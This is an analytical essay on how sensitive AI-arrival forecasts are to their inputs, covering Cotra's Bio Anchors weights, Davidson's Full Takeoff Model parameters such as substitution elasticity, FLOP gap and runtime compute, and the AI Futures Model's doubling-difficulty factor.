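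To apply this to Cotra's anchors, we need the shapes of their distributions as well as their medians. For illustration only, we replace each distribution with a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 4.5 OOM. At that width, a curve centred on 10³¹ FLOP loses about 10% of its probability when low requirements are removed as Cotra removed them, which matches the loss she reports for the short-horizon anchor. The median of the mixture is then about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and its density there is 0.06 per OOM.

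| Ten percentage points moved | Difference at the median | Shift in requirement | Delay at 0.4 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome to medium horizon | 0.09 | 0.14 OOM | 0.3 years |
| Short to medium horizon | 0.26 | 0.4 OOM | 1.1 years |
| Medium to long horizon | 0.30 | 0.5 OOM | 1.2 years |
| Short to long horizon | 0.56 | 0.9 OOM | 2.2 years |
| Short horizon to evolution | 0.73 | 1.2 OOM | 2.9 years |

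Only the genome and medium-horizon anchors are so close that the choice between them barely matters. Their medians are one order of magnitude apart, while each distribution spans well over 10. Neighbouring neural-network anchors are about 3.5 orders of magnitude apart, so moving ten percentage points of weight between them shifts the arrival date by about a year.

The assumed width of the distributions has little effect on how far the median moves when weight shifts between anchors. Narrower distributions separate the anchors more clearly but raise the density at the median, and the two effects nearly cancel. With a standard deviation of 3 OOM, moving ten percentage points of weight from the short to the long horizon shifts the median by 1 OOM instead of 0.9.

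The table uses the 2020 requirements, but the median date is around 2050. If every anchor has reached its limit on algorithmic savings by then, moving ten points from the short to the long horizon raises the median by only 0.6 OOM. Available compute is then growing more slowly, at about 0.13 OOM a year, because spending has reached Cotra's limit, so the 0.6 OOM adds a delay of four and a half years. Epoch AI's dates suggest a smaller delay of about three years, because the probability rises from 47% to 50% between 2050 and 2052. Moving ten points from the genome to the medium horizon still delays arrival by less than a year by either estimate.

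The illustration also nearly reproduces Cotra's date. At her prices, a dollar buys about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 2050. If the largest economy is then worth $50 trillion, 1% of it buys 2 × 10³² FLOP. The illustrative mixture's median, including the algorithmic savings, is about 1.5 × 10³² FLOP.

### Published alternatives and larger changes

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* makes a stronger claim, that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the model's estimates. The article gives no figures, but the illustration supports the claim for the median. If the medium horizon takes all of the 90% that Cotra divided among six anchors, the median falls by 0.15 OOM, or about four months at 0.4 OOM a year. But the middle half of the distribution narrows from 9 OOM to 7, so the earliest and latest dates look less likely than in Cotra's version.

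Cotra's own figures don't support the article's further suggestion that the choice of horizon barely matters when developers have twelve orders of magnitude to cover. Her short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of that distance.

Cotra's conservative and aggressive scenarios give a 2% and a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2036, compared with 18% in her best guess. Her spreadsheet has separate entries for prices, spending, algorithmic progress and the weights, so the scenarios can differ in all of these at once, and comparing them doesn't show the effect of the middle weights alone. Her 2022 update doesn't show it either, because she changed several things at once.

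Epoch AI's summary of the report lists weights of 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, the reverse of the order in Cotra's text, and slightly different medians for three of the anchors. The table shows how this accidental variation and some larger changes affect the illustrative mixture. The calculations use 2020 requirements, and the rows about horizons keep the other weights the same.

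| Change to the weights | Shift in requirement | Change in arrival date at 0.4 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's weights and medians | +0.3 OOM | 0.7 years later |
| All neural-network weight on the medium horizon | +0.1 OOM | 0.3 years later |
| All neural-network weight on the short horizon | −2.7 OOM | 7 years earlier |
| All neural-network weight on the long horizon | +3.0 OOM | 7 years later |
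| "None of these" raised to 25% | +1.7 OOM | 4 years later |
| Chance that the long-horizon requirement or less is enough cut to one-third | +4.3 OOM | 11 years later |

Someone who is sure that short horizons are enough and someone who is sure that long ones are necessary would therefore differ by 14 years. With the smaller gap and slower growth of the 2050s, the difference could be closer to 30. The short-horizon view is plausible. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute, which would favour the short horizon. Karnofsky also reports that some technical reviewers thought Cotra had overestimated how much compute it would take to learn the important tasks.

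In one of Cotra's simple models, training consists mostly of short tasks, with progressively fewer examples of longer ones. The effective horizon is about 15 minutes if each step up in length uses 80% of the remaining examples, and 4.4 years if it uses 20%. The compute requirement therefore differs by more than 5 OOM, and Cotra was very uncertain which kind of picture was right.

The last two rows of the table use values that Cotra herself considered defensible. She could see someone giving "none of these" 25%, though not 50%. She could also see someone putting the chance that the long-horizon requirement is sufficient closer to a third than to her own 80%. Both changes shift weight toward higher compute requirements and have a much larger effect than an argument about the genome anchor.

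### Do the anchors support one another?

One objection is that the small effect of some reweightings shows little, because all six anchors rest on the same premise. Cotra assumes that developers can produce transformative AI by applying enough computation to training methods like those of 2020. If that is wrong, all the anchors are wrong, and reweighting them doesn't help. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method partly because he expected a change of approach too fundamental to count as an improvement in algorithms.

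Most of the anchors also depend on the same estimate of the brain's computation. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as Cotra thought, an AI built to match it would be ten times larger and, with α at 0.8, would need about six times as many training examples. The compute requirement would rise by 1.8 OOM for the three neural-network anchors and by 1 OOM for the lifetime and genome anchors, while the evolution anchor would not change. In the illustrative mixture, the median rises by about 1.6 OOM, which delays arrival by four years at 0.4 OOM a year. That is more than ten times the effect of moving ten percentage points of weight from the genome anchor to the medium-horizon anchor.

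Cotra treated the anchors as competing hypotheses about the minimum computation required, at most one of which is right, rather than as independent measurements that confirm one another. Disagreement between them therefore widens her forecast.

She also argued that her median could be useful even if developers take a different route, because by the time they can afford the brute-force route, someone may have taken it or found a cheaper one. Karnofsky similarly defended the report as a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI will take. He added that a need for new breakthroughs would make the forecast too early only if researchers couldn't make them in the coming decades.

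Yudkowsky replied that a limit of this kind holds only if the brute-force route would work at all, which he doubted. He and Cotra therefore disagree about how much weight "none of these" should have, and her 10% is a judgment that can't be checked against her six anchors. The argument for an upper limit also supports the later dates better than the median. If a route that needs less compute is likely to turn up first, 2050 is too late as a median, however the weights are divided among the anchors.

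## Task substitution, workforce size and runtime compute in the Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model also starts from Cotra's anchors. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, raises her training requirements by one order of magnitude (OOM), because AI that can do every cognitive task is harder to achieve than transformative AI. He also cuts the probability of needing more compute than evolution from 10% to 4%.

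His bigger change is the feedback loop through which partly capable AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms. The loop adds several inputs, including how far AI work on some tasks can make up for scarce human work on others, the number of researchers, and the computing power available to run trained AI (runtime compute). Substitution between tasks affects the length of takeoff much more than the arrival date. The number of researchers has almost no effect unless runtime compute is scarce. Runtime compute seldom limits automation in the model, but a surplus can bring arrival forward by several years if developers use it to make up for a smaller training run.

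### From training runs to automated tasks

The model advances in small time steps. Each step starts with the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. With Davidson's best-guess values, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP (with 2020 algorithms) and all of them at 10³⁶. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task only if organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year.

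The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives separate production functions to goods and services, hardware research and software research, and AI takes over a share of the tasks in each. More research improves chips and algorithms, and a larger economy increases training budgets. The next training run is therefore bigger, AI can do more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

Davidson assumes that investment grows faster once AI can do about 6% of tasks, because governments and companies then recognise its economic potential. Inputs to hardware research go from growing 4% a year to about 17%, and inputs to software research from 20% to about 25%. He also makes research slightly easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI that can do 20% of all tasks might already do 40% of research tasks.

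With Tom Davidson's best-guess values, takeoff lasts about five years, compared with about 12 if AI contributed nothing to its own development.

### When people still have to do some of the tasks

How much AI helps depends on what happens to output when AI does some tasks in huge quantities and people still have to do the rest. Davidson uses a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

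Y = (Σ aᵢ xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, xᵢ is the amount of work on task i, and aᵢ is that task's weight. The parameter ρ determines how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is 1, the tasks are perfect substitutes, and enough work on any one can replace all the others. If ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1, and the scarcest kind of work limits output. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, an elasticity of two-thirds, although he describes the evidence for it as only weakly relevant.

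Suppose there are ten equally important tasks and ten workers, one on each, and call their total output 1. If AI takes over five tasks, two workers can do each of the other five. If the AI does twice as much work on each of its tasks as one person did, output doubles to 2. Output keeps rising as the AI does more, but with ρ at −0.5 it can never exceed 8, because the other five tasks still have only two workers each.

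If AI does a share x of the tasks and at least matches people on each, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). With unlimited AI, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ), which is 1/(1 − x)^3 when ρ = −0.5.

| Share of tasks AI does | AI only keeps up with people | Unlimited AI, ρ = −1 | Unlimited AI, ρ = −0.5 | Unlimited AI, ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
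| 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 75% | 4 | 16 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Changing ρ from −1 to −0.5 raises output by only about 5% when AI does 5% of tasks, but tenfold when AI does 90%. Two people who disagree about ρ will therefore expect nearly the same rate of progress while humans do most of the work. Their forecasts diverge sharply only when few tasks are left to automate and full automation is close.

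The full model is less explosive than the bottom row suggests because Davidson reserves a fixed share of tasks for physical capital, such as machines and buildings, which neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task, but with no extra capital, would multiply GDP by about six and progress in hardware research by about 100. In software research, computing power for experiments takes the place of capital, which raises the separate question of how easily labour and compute can substitute for each other.

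### Arrival date and takeoff length

To find out which inputs matter most, Davidson moved each one from a conservative to an aggressive value and held the rest fixed. He ranked them by their effect on the length of takeoff:

1. The training requirement for AI that can do all cognitive tasks
2. The FLOP gap
3. The parallelisation penalty, which makes doubling research effort less than double the rate of progress
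4. The returns to software research
5. How much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. How much the remaining human tasks hold back research
7. How far longer thinking by AI can replace training

The sixth item involves ρ. Davidson's summary has no equivalent ranking for the arrival date, and it doesn't say how many years either result moves when ρ changes. The model's programmers call the test "a superficial sensitivity analysis" in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even the order of the list deserves some caution.

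Davidson's other results limit how far ρ could move the arrival date. In his best-guess run, takeoff lasts five years, from 20% automation in about 2039 to full automation in 2044. If the remaining human tasks were no obstacle and takeoff were instantaneous, full automation would come five years earlier. If AI stopped helping at 20% automation, takeoff would last 12 years and full automation would come seven years later. Neither extreme is realistic. Even with the lowest possible elasticity, people can move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, so AI always helps to some extent.

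These limits ignore the effect of ρ before 20% automation, but a rough calculation suggests it is small. Suppose human effort alone raises effective compute by 4 OOM in 12 years, as in Davidson's best guess without AI's help. AI's share of tasks, x, rises steadily from zero to 20% over 2 OOM, then from 20% to 100% over another 4 OOM. AI's contribution multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − x)^k, where k is lower if the remaining human tasks limit progress more.

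| k | From zero to 20% of tasks | Takeoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 years | 7.2 years | 12.8 years |
| 1 | 5.4 years | 4.8 years | 10.2 years |
| 2 | 4.9 years | 2.6 years | 7.4 years |

The middle row comes close to Davidson's five-year takeoff. The values of k don't correspond to particular values of ρ, because scarce capital and diminishing returns to research also limit the pace. Still, the calculation shows that takeoff shortens by 4.6 years between the top and bottom rows, while the period before it shortens by only 0.8 years.

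The total shift of 5.4 years is modest compared with the spread of arrival dates. In Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs, the 10% date is 2030 and the 80% date is 2070, so the shift covers 13% of that interval. For takeoff, the 10% and 80% values are 0.8 and 7.6 years, and a change of 4.6 years covers two-thirds of that range.

The value of ρ matters little for estimating whether advanced AI will arrive in the 2030s or the 2060s, but it could matter a great deal to a government that wants to know how long it will have to respond after AI starts doing a substantial share of the work.

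### The FLOP gap

The FLOP gap affects the two results in opposite directions. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

The evidence for this range is indirect. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* puts the best Go players about 2,800 rating points above an intermediate amateur. Each doubling of training compute raised the rating of the Go program AlphaGo by 300 to 700 points, so covering the human range would take four to nine doublings, or about 1 to 3 orders of magnitude.

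He makes a similar calculation for brain size. If a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points, a brain ten times as large adds about 110. He assumes that training compute grows with the square of a model's size, so a tenfold increase in size would take 2 OOM more training compute. Neither estimate accounts for some tasks being far easier for AI than others. Extrapolations of how language models perform on different tests point to a gap of about 5 OOM.

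A reviewer of the report objected to this approach in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. AI has already gone from below the worst human players to above the best in some games while barely starting on other kinds of work, so the range of human skill in one game is weak evidence of the distance between the easiest and hardest jobs. The reviewer also pointed out that several of the estimates are lower bounds, so Davidson should have relied on the highest instead of averaging them, as he appeared to do. On this view, the gap is probably wider than 4 OOM.

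A wider gap makes takeoff longer, but it also makes full automation arrive sooner. Suppose full automation still requires 10³⁶ FLOP. With a gap of 4 OOM, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP and helps with the rest of the scale-up. With a gap of 2 OOM, AI can't do 20% of tasks until 10³⁴ FLOP, so developers have to get from 10³² to 10³⁴ with much less help.

The previous table assumes that human effort alone covers 0.33 OOM a year and that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 2.5 during takeoff. These assumptions give a rough idea of the size of the effect. For simplicity, the figures below ignore any help from AI before takeoff.

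| FLOP gap | AI can do 20% of tasks | Takeoff | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOM | 6 years later | 2.4 years | 3.6 years later |
| 4 OOM | – | 4.8 years | – |
| 6 OOM | 6 years earlier | 7.2 years | 3.6 years earlier |

Varying the FLOP gap across Davidson's full range of 1 to 8 OOM would move the arrival date by nearly 13 years, about a third of the interval between his 10% and 80% dates. That is too much to call the FLOP gap an insensitive input. Davidson also says that the difference between his dates and Cotra's depends heavily on the size of the FLOP gap.

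His scenarios can be confusing because he calls a value aggressive if it makes takeoff faster, so a narrow gap counts as aggressive even though it delays arrival. Setting every input to its aggressive value therefore doesn't produce the earliest possible arrival date. The reviewer found this counterintuitive and advised him to point it out wherever it might come up.

In practice, the gap can't vary independently of the training requirement. If developers are only 3 OOM short of full automation and AI can't yet do 20% of tasks, the gap must be smaller than 3 OOM. Davidson discards random draws that imply AI can already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks or 5% of research tasks, which lowers the median gap in his simulations from 4 OOM to 3.3. He also makes wide gaps more likely when the requirement is high, reasoning that if some tasks need a very large amount of training compute, there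 is more room for AI to become useful before it can do them.

This correlation offsets part of the delay from a higher requirement, as his comparison with Cotra's model illustrates:

| Training requirement | FLOP gap | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 3 OOM | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 4 OOM | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 6 OOM | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the requirement a millionfold delays arrival by 19 years in Cotra's model but only 12 in Davidson's. The true contrast may be smaller, because at least one of Davidson's figures must be wrong. He lists the difference between the two models in the last row as eight years, but the dates are 12 years apart.

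### The training requirement

The training requirement has a larger effect than any of these inputs. Davidson ran his Monte Carlo analysis twice, once with Cotra's distribution adjusted as described above and once with a distribution with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP.

| Result | Median requirement about 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of full automation by | 2030 | 2027 |
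| 50% chance by | 2043 | 2034 |
| 80% chance by | 2070 | 2044 |
| 90% chance by | 2100 or later | 2055 |
| Median takeoff | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |

(For the first distribution, the medians quoted earlier from the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* are slightly higher.)

Lowering the requirement by 5 OOM makes the median date 9.6 years earlier, or 1.9 years per OOM. This is close to what the simple arrival-date formula gives at Davidson's growth rates. Later dates move much further, with the 80% date coming 26 years earlier, because they reflect runs with high requirements and slow progress, in which every OOM takes longer.

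The range of disagreement about the training requirement is also much wider than five orders of magnitude, since the medians of Cotra's anchors span 13. That disagreement could move the arrival date by several decades, while the dispute about ρ seems to move it by a few years at most.

The requirement is also at the top of Davidson's list for takeoff length. A low requirement limits the size of the FLOP gap. It also means AI becomes useful while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers can enlarge training runs quickly by taking a larger share instead of waiting for manufacturers to produce more.

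### How many people and how many copies

To automate a task, developers need an AI that can do it and enough computing power to replace everyone who does it now. Full automation therefore arrives once developers can both train the AI and run enough copies of it. If training takes longer, an error in an input that affects only when they can run enough copies won't change the arrival date, unless the error is large enough to move that date past the training date.

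In Davidson's best guess, developers who can train the AI have far more runtime compute, the computing power available for running AI, than they need. Suppose they complete a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, which requires computers that perform 10²⁹ FLOP/s. If each copy of the AI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the same computers can then run 10¹³ (10 trillion) copies, the number Davidson gives. The training and per-copy figures both use 2020 algorithms, and the calculation assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI as much as the compute needed to train it. Davidson concludes that runtime compute is "rarely a bottleneck".

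The size of the research workforce hardly matters for the same reason. Suppose a modeller enters 1.6 million software researchers and 16 million hardware researchers, both 100 times too high. The AI would then have to do 100 times as much work as it should before it could replace them. But 10 trillion copies of the AI would outnumber even the inflated hardware workforce by about 600,000 to one, so the mistake doesn't delay automation.

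The mistake could also affect the rate of human progress, but there it largely cancels out. In Davidson's model, each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings in the efficiency of algorithms, and each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of price-performance. If past and future research inputs are all 100 times too high, they still double at the same times. An error in the workforce's growth rate wouldn't cancel out.

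The number of AI copies per researcher also affects how much research gets done after AI takes over part of the work, but this effect is also small when the elasticity is low, because the tasks that still need people limit output. Suppose AI does half of all research tasks and ρ is −0.5. If AI does a million times as much work on each of those tasks as people did, research output is 7.98 times the original level. If the workforce is instead 100 times larger relative to the AI, so that AI does only 10,000 times as much, output is 7.78 times the original level.

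The same error matters much more when the margin is smaller. If AI does 200 times as much work on each task as people did, output is 6.6 times the original level. With a hundredth as many copies per researcher, AI only just keeps up with people, and output is twice the original level.

### Low training requirements

The margin is large because the training requirement is high. Developers able to do a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP must have a vast amount of computing power, which they can use to run the AI once training ends. If the requirement is lower, they meet it sooner but have less computing power when they do. Davidson acknowledges in the *Takeoff speeds report* that the assumption of sufficient runtime compute fails when training requirements are low.

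How quickly the margin disappears depends on why the requirement is low. If the AI learns from shorter or fewer examples, each copy may still need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run, but if a smaller AI is good enough, each copy also needs less compute to run. The last column below uses Davidson's assumption that training compute grows with the square of a model's size. Both columns count only the computers used for a four-month training run.

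| Training requirement | Copies if each needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | Copies if the AI is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| 10³¹ FLOP | 100 million | 30 billion |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 100,000 | 1 billion |

Davidson warns that below about 10²⁸ FLOP, there may be too few copies to speed up research much. The middle column is consistent with this, since a hundred thousand copies is not many more than the tens of thousands of people he counts as working on software for the most advanced AI.

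The workforce error starts to matter at this point. The model assumes 1.6 million software researchers, so 100,000 copies would fall short by a factor of 16. If the real number is 16,000, there would be about six copies per researcher. Closing a 16-fold gap takes a little over a year if effective compute grows 10.7-fold annually, as it has recently, so the incorrect workforce figure would add a delay of about that length, though it has no effect at 10³⁶ FLOP.

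Replacing all the world's cognitive workers requires far more copies of the AI than automating research does. If training takes 10³¹ FLOP, the training computers could run 100 million copies, which could do the work of about 440 million full-time employees because they don't sleep or take holidays. Using all of the world's AI chips might triple that. This is more than enough for research, but the world has billions of workers. Davidson's exception therefore probably applies to his own definition of full automation if training takes around 10³¹ FLOP, unless the AI is also much smaller than he assumes.

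Davidson's simulations show a mild version of this effect. The median date for training AI that can do every task is 2043.2, and the median for full automation is 2043.3. At the 10% mark, where low requirements are common, the dates are 2029.1 and 2029.6. That half-year delay is still short, partly because the number of AI copies grows quickly once AI does most of the research. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says developers can typically run 10 billion copies less than two years after first training such an AI.

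### Longer thinking

The calculations so far assume that an AI uses about as much computation on a task as a brain-sized network would in normal use. Developers can use more computation to improve an AI's answers, either by letting it reason for longer or by generating many attempts and choosing the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and evaluating them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. AI developers now rely heavily on such methods, which makes runtime compute more important.

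One effect of abundant runtime compute is that it can lower the training requirement. Davidson considers a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP, 100 times smaller than full automation would normally require. The developers have enough computing power to run 100 billion copies of the full-sized AI. If they use that power to let the smaller AI think for longer, they might get as much work from it as from a billion full-sized copies. He thinks this could reduce the necessary training run by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, possibly more, and finds it brings his best-guess arrival date forward by about five years.

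Runtime compute can affect the arrival date considerably even when it isn't a bottleneck, because developers can use the surplus to make up for a smaller training run. The reviewer noticed that Davidson had switched this option off in the version under review, and urged him to turn it on because the results were so sensitive to it and developers seemed very likely to use it. From a theoretical analysis, the reviewer estimated that the tradeoff is limited to about 3 orders of magnitude.

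When the training requirement is low, developers have less surplus runtime compute to use. Suppose full automation normally requires 10³¹ FLOP and developers try the same trade with a run of 10²⁹. They could run a million full-sized copies, but after the trade they would get the work of only 10,000. That is comparable to the number of people working on the most advanced AI and far too few to automate the economy. Anyone with a low estimate of the training requirement should therefore expect this trade to bring full automation forward by less than five years.

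Long thinking also reduces the number of AI copies that can run. If an AI needs 100 times as much computation per task to reach the required standard, every figure in the middle column of the table falls by a factor of 100. At 10³¹ FLOP, a million copies remain. They would still far outnumber the researchers working on the most advanced AI, but would be a tiny fraction of the world's workforce. For research alone, runtime compute would become scarce at around 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 10²⁸.

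Long thinking also makes each hour of work more expensive, and companies won't replace people with AI that costs more. Davidson estimates in the *Takeoff speeds report* that running an AI at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $10 an hour at the rental prices of the time. At the 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar estimated earlier for late 2025, an hour at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s costs about $13. With 100 times as much thinking, it would cost about $1,300, more than most employers pay for an hour of work. Better algorithms since 2020 should have reduced these costs, but how much depends on whether they save as much computation in running AI as in training it.

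How long a shortage of copies would delay full automation depends mainly on how fast computing power is growing by then. In Davidson's simulations, one year before full automation, price-performance doubles every 0.3 years and the efficiency of algorithms every 0.2 years. Together they add about 2.5 OOM a year, enough to remove a tenfold shortage in five months and a thousandfold shortage in 14 months. But if chips or electricity were so scarce that only algorithms improved, and they improved at their recent rate of threefold a year, the same shortages would last about two years and six years. The six-year delay is more than half as long as the shift in Davidson's median date when the training requirement is lowered by 5 OOM.

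## Minor parameters of the AI Futures Model

Davidson took his training requirement from Cotra's anchors. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates this requirement from the tasks that AI systems can already do, which the project now considers better evidence than comparisons with the brain. The date of the model's first milestone depends mostly on three of its 33 parameters, all of which concern the growth of the time horizon. One of them can move the date by two decades.

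The milestone is an automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. In a later version of the definition, the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

### From task horizons to a date

The model uses the time horizon at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than the 50% version described earlier. It reaches a date in five steps:

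1. The forecaster projects the leading developer's computing power and human workforce. Fixed shares of the computing power go to training, experiments and running AI coders.
2. The model estimates how effective compute has grown and matches it to the horizons of released AI systems. This shows how much more effective compute it takes to double the horizon.
3. It extends that relationship until the horizon is as long as the forecaster thinks an automated coder needs. The effective compute at that point is the training requirement.
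4. An S-shaped curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each lower level of effective compute. The curve reaches 100% at the requirement, and its slope depends on how much AI speeds up coding today.
5. Faster coding allows more experiments, and experiments lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute. The model repeats this until effective compute meets the requirement.

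In the arrival-date formula, steps 2 and 3 set R, while steps 4 and 5 change g by adding AI's own contribution to research. With co-author Eli Lifland's median values, AI made software research only 1.1 times as fast in December 2025, and doubling AI's contribution would make research only 9% faster. Parameters that act through this contribution therefore can't move the date much until AI is already close to automating coding.

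### Debated inputs with small effects

The developers published a basic sensitivity analysis and assigned the five main sliders on the model's website to the inputs that most affect the coding date and takeoff. The coding date depends most on the current doubling time of the horizon, the horizon that an automated coder needs, and the factor by which each doubling gets easier or harder. The time from an automated coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves.

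METR's Thomas Kwa called the ceiling of the automation curve, 105% of coding tasks, somewhat arbitrary. With a ceiling of 100%, AI would never quite automate all coding. In step 3, however, the developers set the point where the curve crosses 100%, so the ceiling affects only the path to that point.

Kwa also assumed no substitution between tasks, whereas the AI Futures Model allows a little (ρ = −2, an elasticity of one-third). Suppose AI can do half of all coding tasks in unlimited quantities. Under the Full Takeoff Model's formula, coding labour doubles without substitution and rises 2.8-fold with it, a difference of 41%. The AI Futures Model then takes roughly the square root of coding labour, because adding coders in parallel brings diminishing returns, and the difference falls to 19%. Coding is only one input to experiments. If it had a weight of one-third, with computing power making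 up the rest, substitution would make research just 6% faster.

When AI can do 95% of coding tasks, the same calculation gives a difference of 28%. By then little progress remains to be made, so the faster pace moves the arrival date only a little.

The division of computing power between training, experiments and AI coders is another example. When a reader asked why the model didn't use the best division at each point in time, one of the developers replied that they had given this low priority because they expected other things to affect the results more. This guess is reasonable, but they had not tested it.

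AI Futures Project gives some sizes in years by comparing the new model with the one it published alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. With median parameters, the date of a superhuman coder (a somewhat more demanding milestone) moved from January 2027 to December 2031:

| Change from the earlier model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before full coding automation | About 2 years |
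| Slower growth of computing power and workforce | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year |
| Revised parameters, mostly for the horizon trend | About 1 year |

The two-year item includes a bug fix and a correction to the earlier model's poor handling of diminishing returns. The table gives a sense of scale, but it isn't a sensitivity analysis, because these changes affect the model's structure as well as its inputs. Each change to how the model treats debated questions about AI research moved the date by a year or two.

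None of these shifts is trivial for a forecast this near. Lifland's overall forecast in December 2025 had a 10% date of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90% date of 2085. One year is 20% of the time between his 10% date and his median, but less than 2% of the time between his 10% and 90% dates.

### The doubling-difficulty factor

The dominant input is the doubling difficulty growth factor. If it is 1, every doubling of the horizon takes the same number of orders of magnitude of effective compute. If it is 0.9, each doubling takes 10% fewer than the one before, so the horizon grows faster than exponentially. If it is above 1, each doubling takes more than the one before.

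Let D be the time that the next doubling takes, n the number of doublings still needed, and d the factor. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the wait is:

D × (1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = D × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

For illustration, the table applies this formula to an AI with an assumed 80% horizon of half an hour. The next doubling takes 5.5 months, the median that Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo used in December 2025, and a year of work is 2,000 hours. The columns give three views of the horizon an automated coder needs.

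| Factor d | One year | Three years | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2.6 years | 2.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.90 | 3.3 years | 3.5 years | 4.0 years |
| 0.95 | 4.2 years | 4.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 1 | 5.5 years | 6.2 years | 8.7 years |
| 1.05 | 7.3 years | 8.6 years | 13.9 years |

Lifland's median requirement was about 125 years and Kokotajlo's was three. The effect of this difference on the arrival date depends on d. Raising the requirement from one year to 125 delays arrival by about four months if d is 0.85, but by more than six years if d is 1.05. If d is 0.9, an infinite horizon is 4.6 years away.

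The factor d has so much influence because its effect accumulates over successive doublings. The wait grows in proportion to the doubling time D, whereas a small increase in d near 1 lengthens it by roughly D × n(n − 1)/2 times the increase, where n is the number of doublings. The multiplier n(n − 1)/2 is 91 for 14 doublings and 171 for 19.

The full model stretches the later dates further because it projects slower future growth in computing power and the workforce. According to METR's research note, changing the factor can move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049, the date for a factor of 1. A forum reader who also set the factor to 1 got 2042. Kokotajlo, using his own values for the other inputs, got 2034, five years later than his usual result. He got 2030 when he also shortened the current doubling time to about four months. One of the developers pointed out that there is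 no latest possible date, since a factor above 1 can delay arrival indefinitely.

The other inputs aren't minor everywhere. With the factor at 1 in every case, arrival still ranges from 2030 to 2049, presumably because the remaining settings differ. One developer also found that raising the factor to 0.99 put the automated coder in January 2040, while leaving the factor alone and raising the current doubling time to 9.5 months put it in December 2039. Superintelligence followed about four years later in both cases. The similar results make sense because the horizon inputs affect the date only through the effective compute that an automated coder requires.

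A dominant input also makes the others look small when a forecaster compares them with the total spread. Suppose uncertainty about d gives the date a standard deviation of eight years, and uncertainty about an independent input gives it one of two years. The combined standard deviation is √(64 + 4), or about 8.2 years. Knowing the second input exactly would narrow the forecast by only 3%, although that input can still move the date by two years in either direction. If d were known, the second input would account for all the remaining spread.

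The factor mattered less in the earlier model, where switching from faster-than-exponential to exponential growth delayed the superhuman coder only from January 2027 to September 2028. AI sped up research much more in that model before coding was fully automated, so the additional doublings probably went by quickly. The factor became more important when the developers made the rest of the model more conservative.

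### Whether the horizon can settle the factor

Kwa objects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the factor. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can take over a three-year project with as much feedback as a human would get from a manager, or that it can do so with less. Forecasters who interpret long horizons differently can agree on every existing measurement and still choose different factors.

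Kokotajlo shared some of this concern when the model came out. He wrote that he was "quite nervous" about relying on the horizon trend, and didn't know whether an automated coder would need a horizon of a month or a century. He also worried that METR would have more or less stopped measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost much more to build and to test on people. Forecasters would then have trouble telling whether the horizon was still growing exponentially or had started to grow faster than that.

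He still prefers a factor below 1 for theoretical reasons. On the natural reading, an AI has a horizon of a given length if people beat it at much longer tasks and it beats people at much shorter ones. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must eventually grow faster than exponentially.

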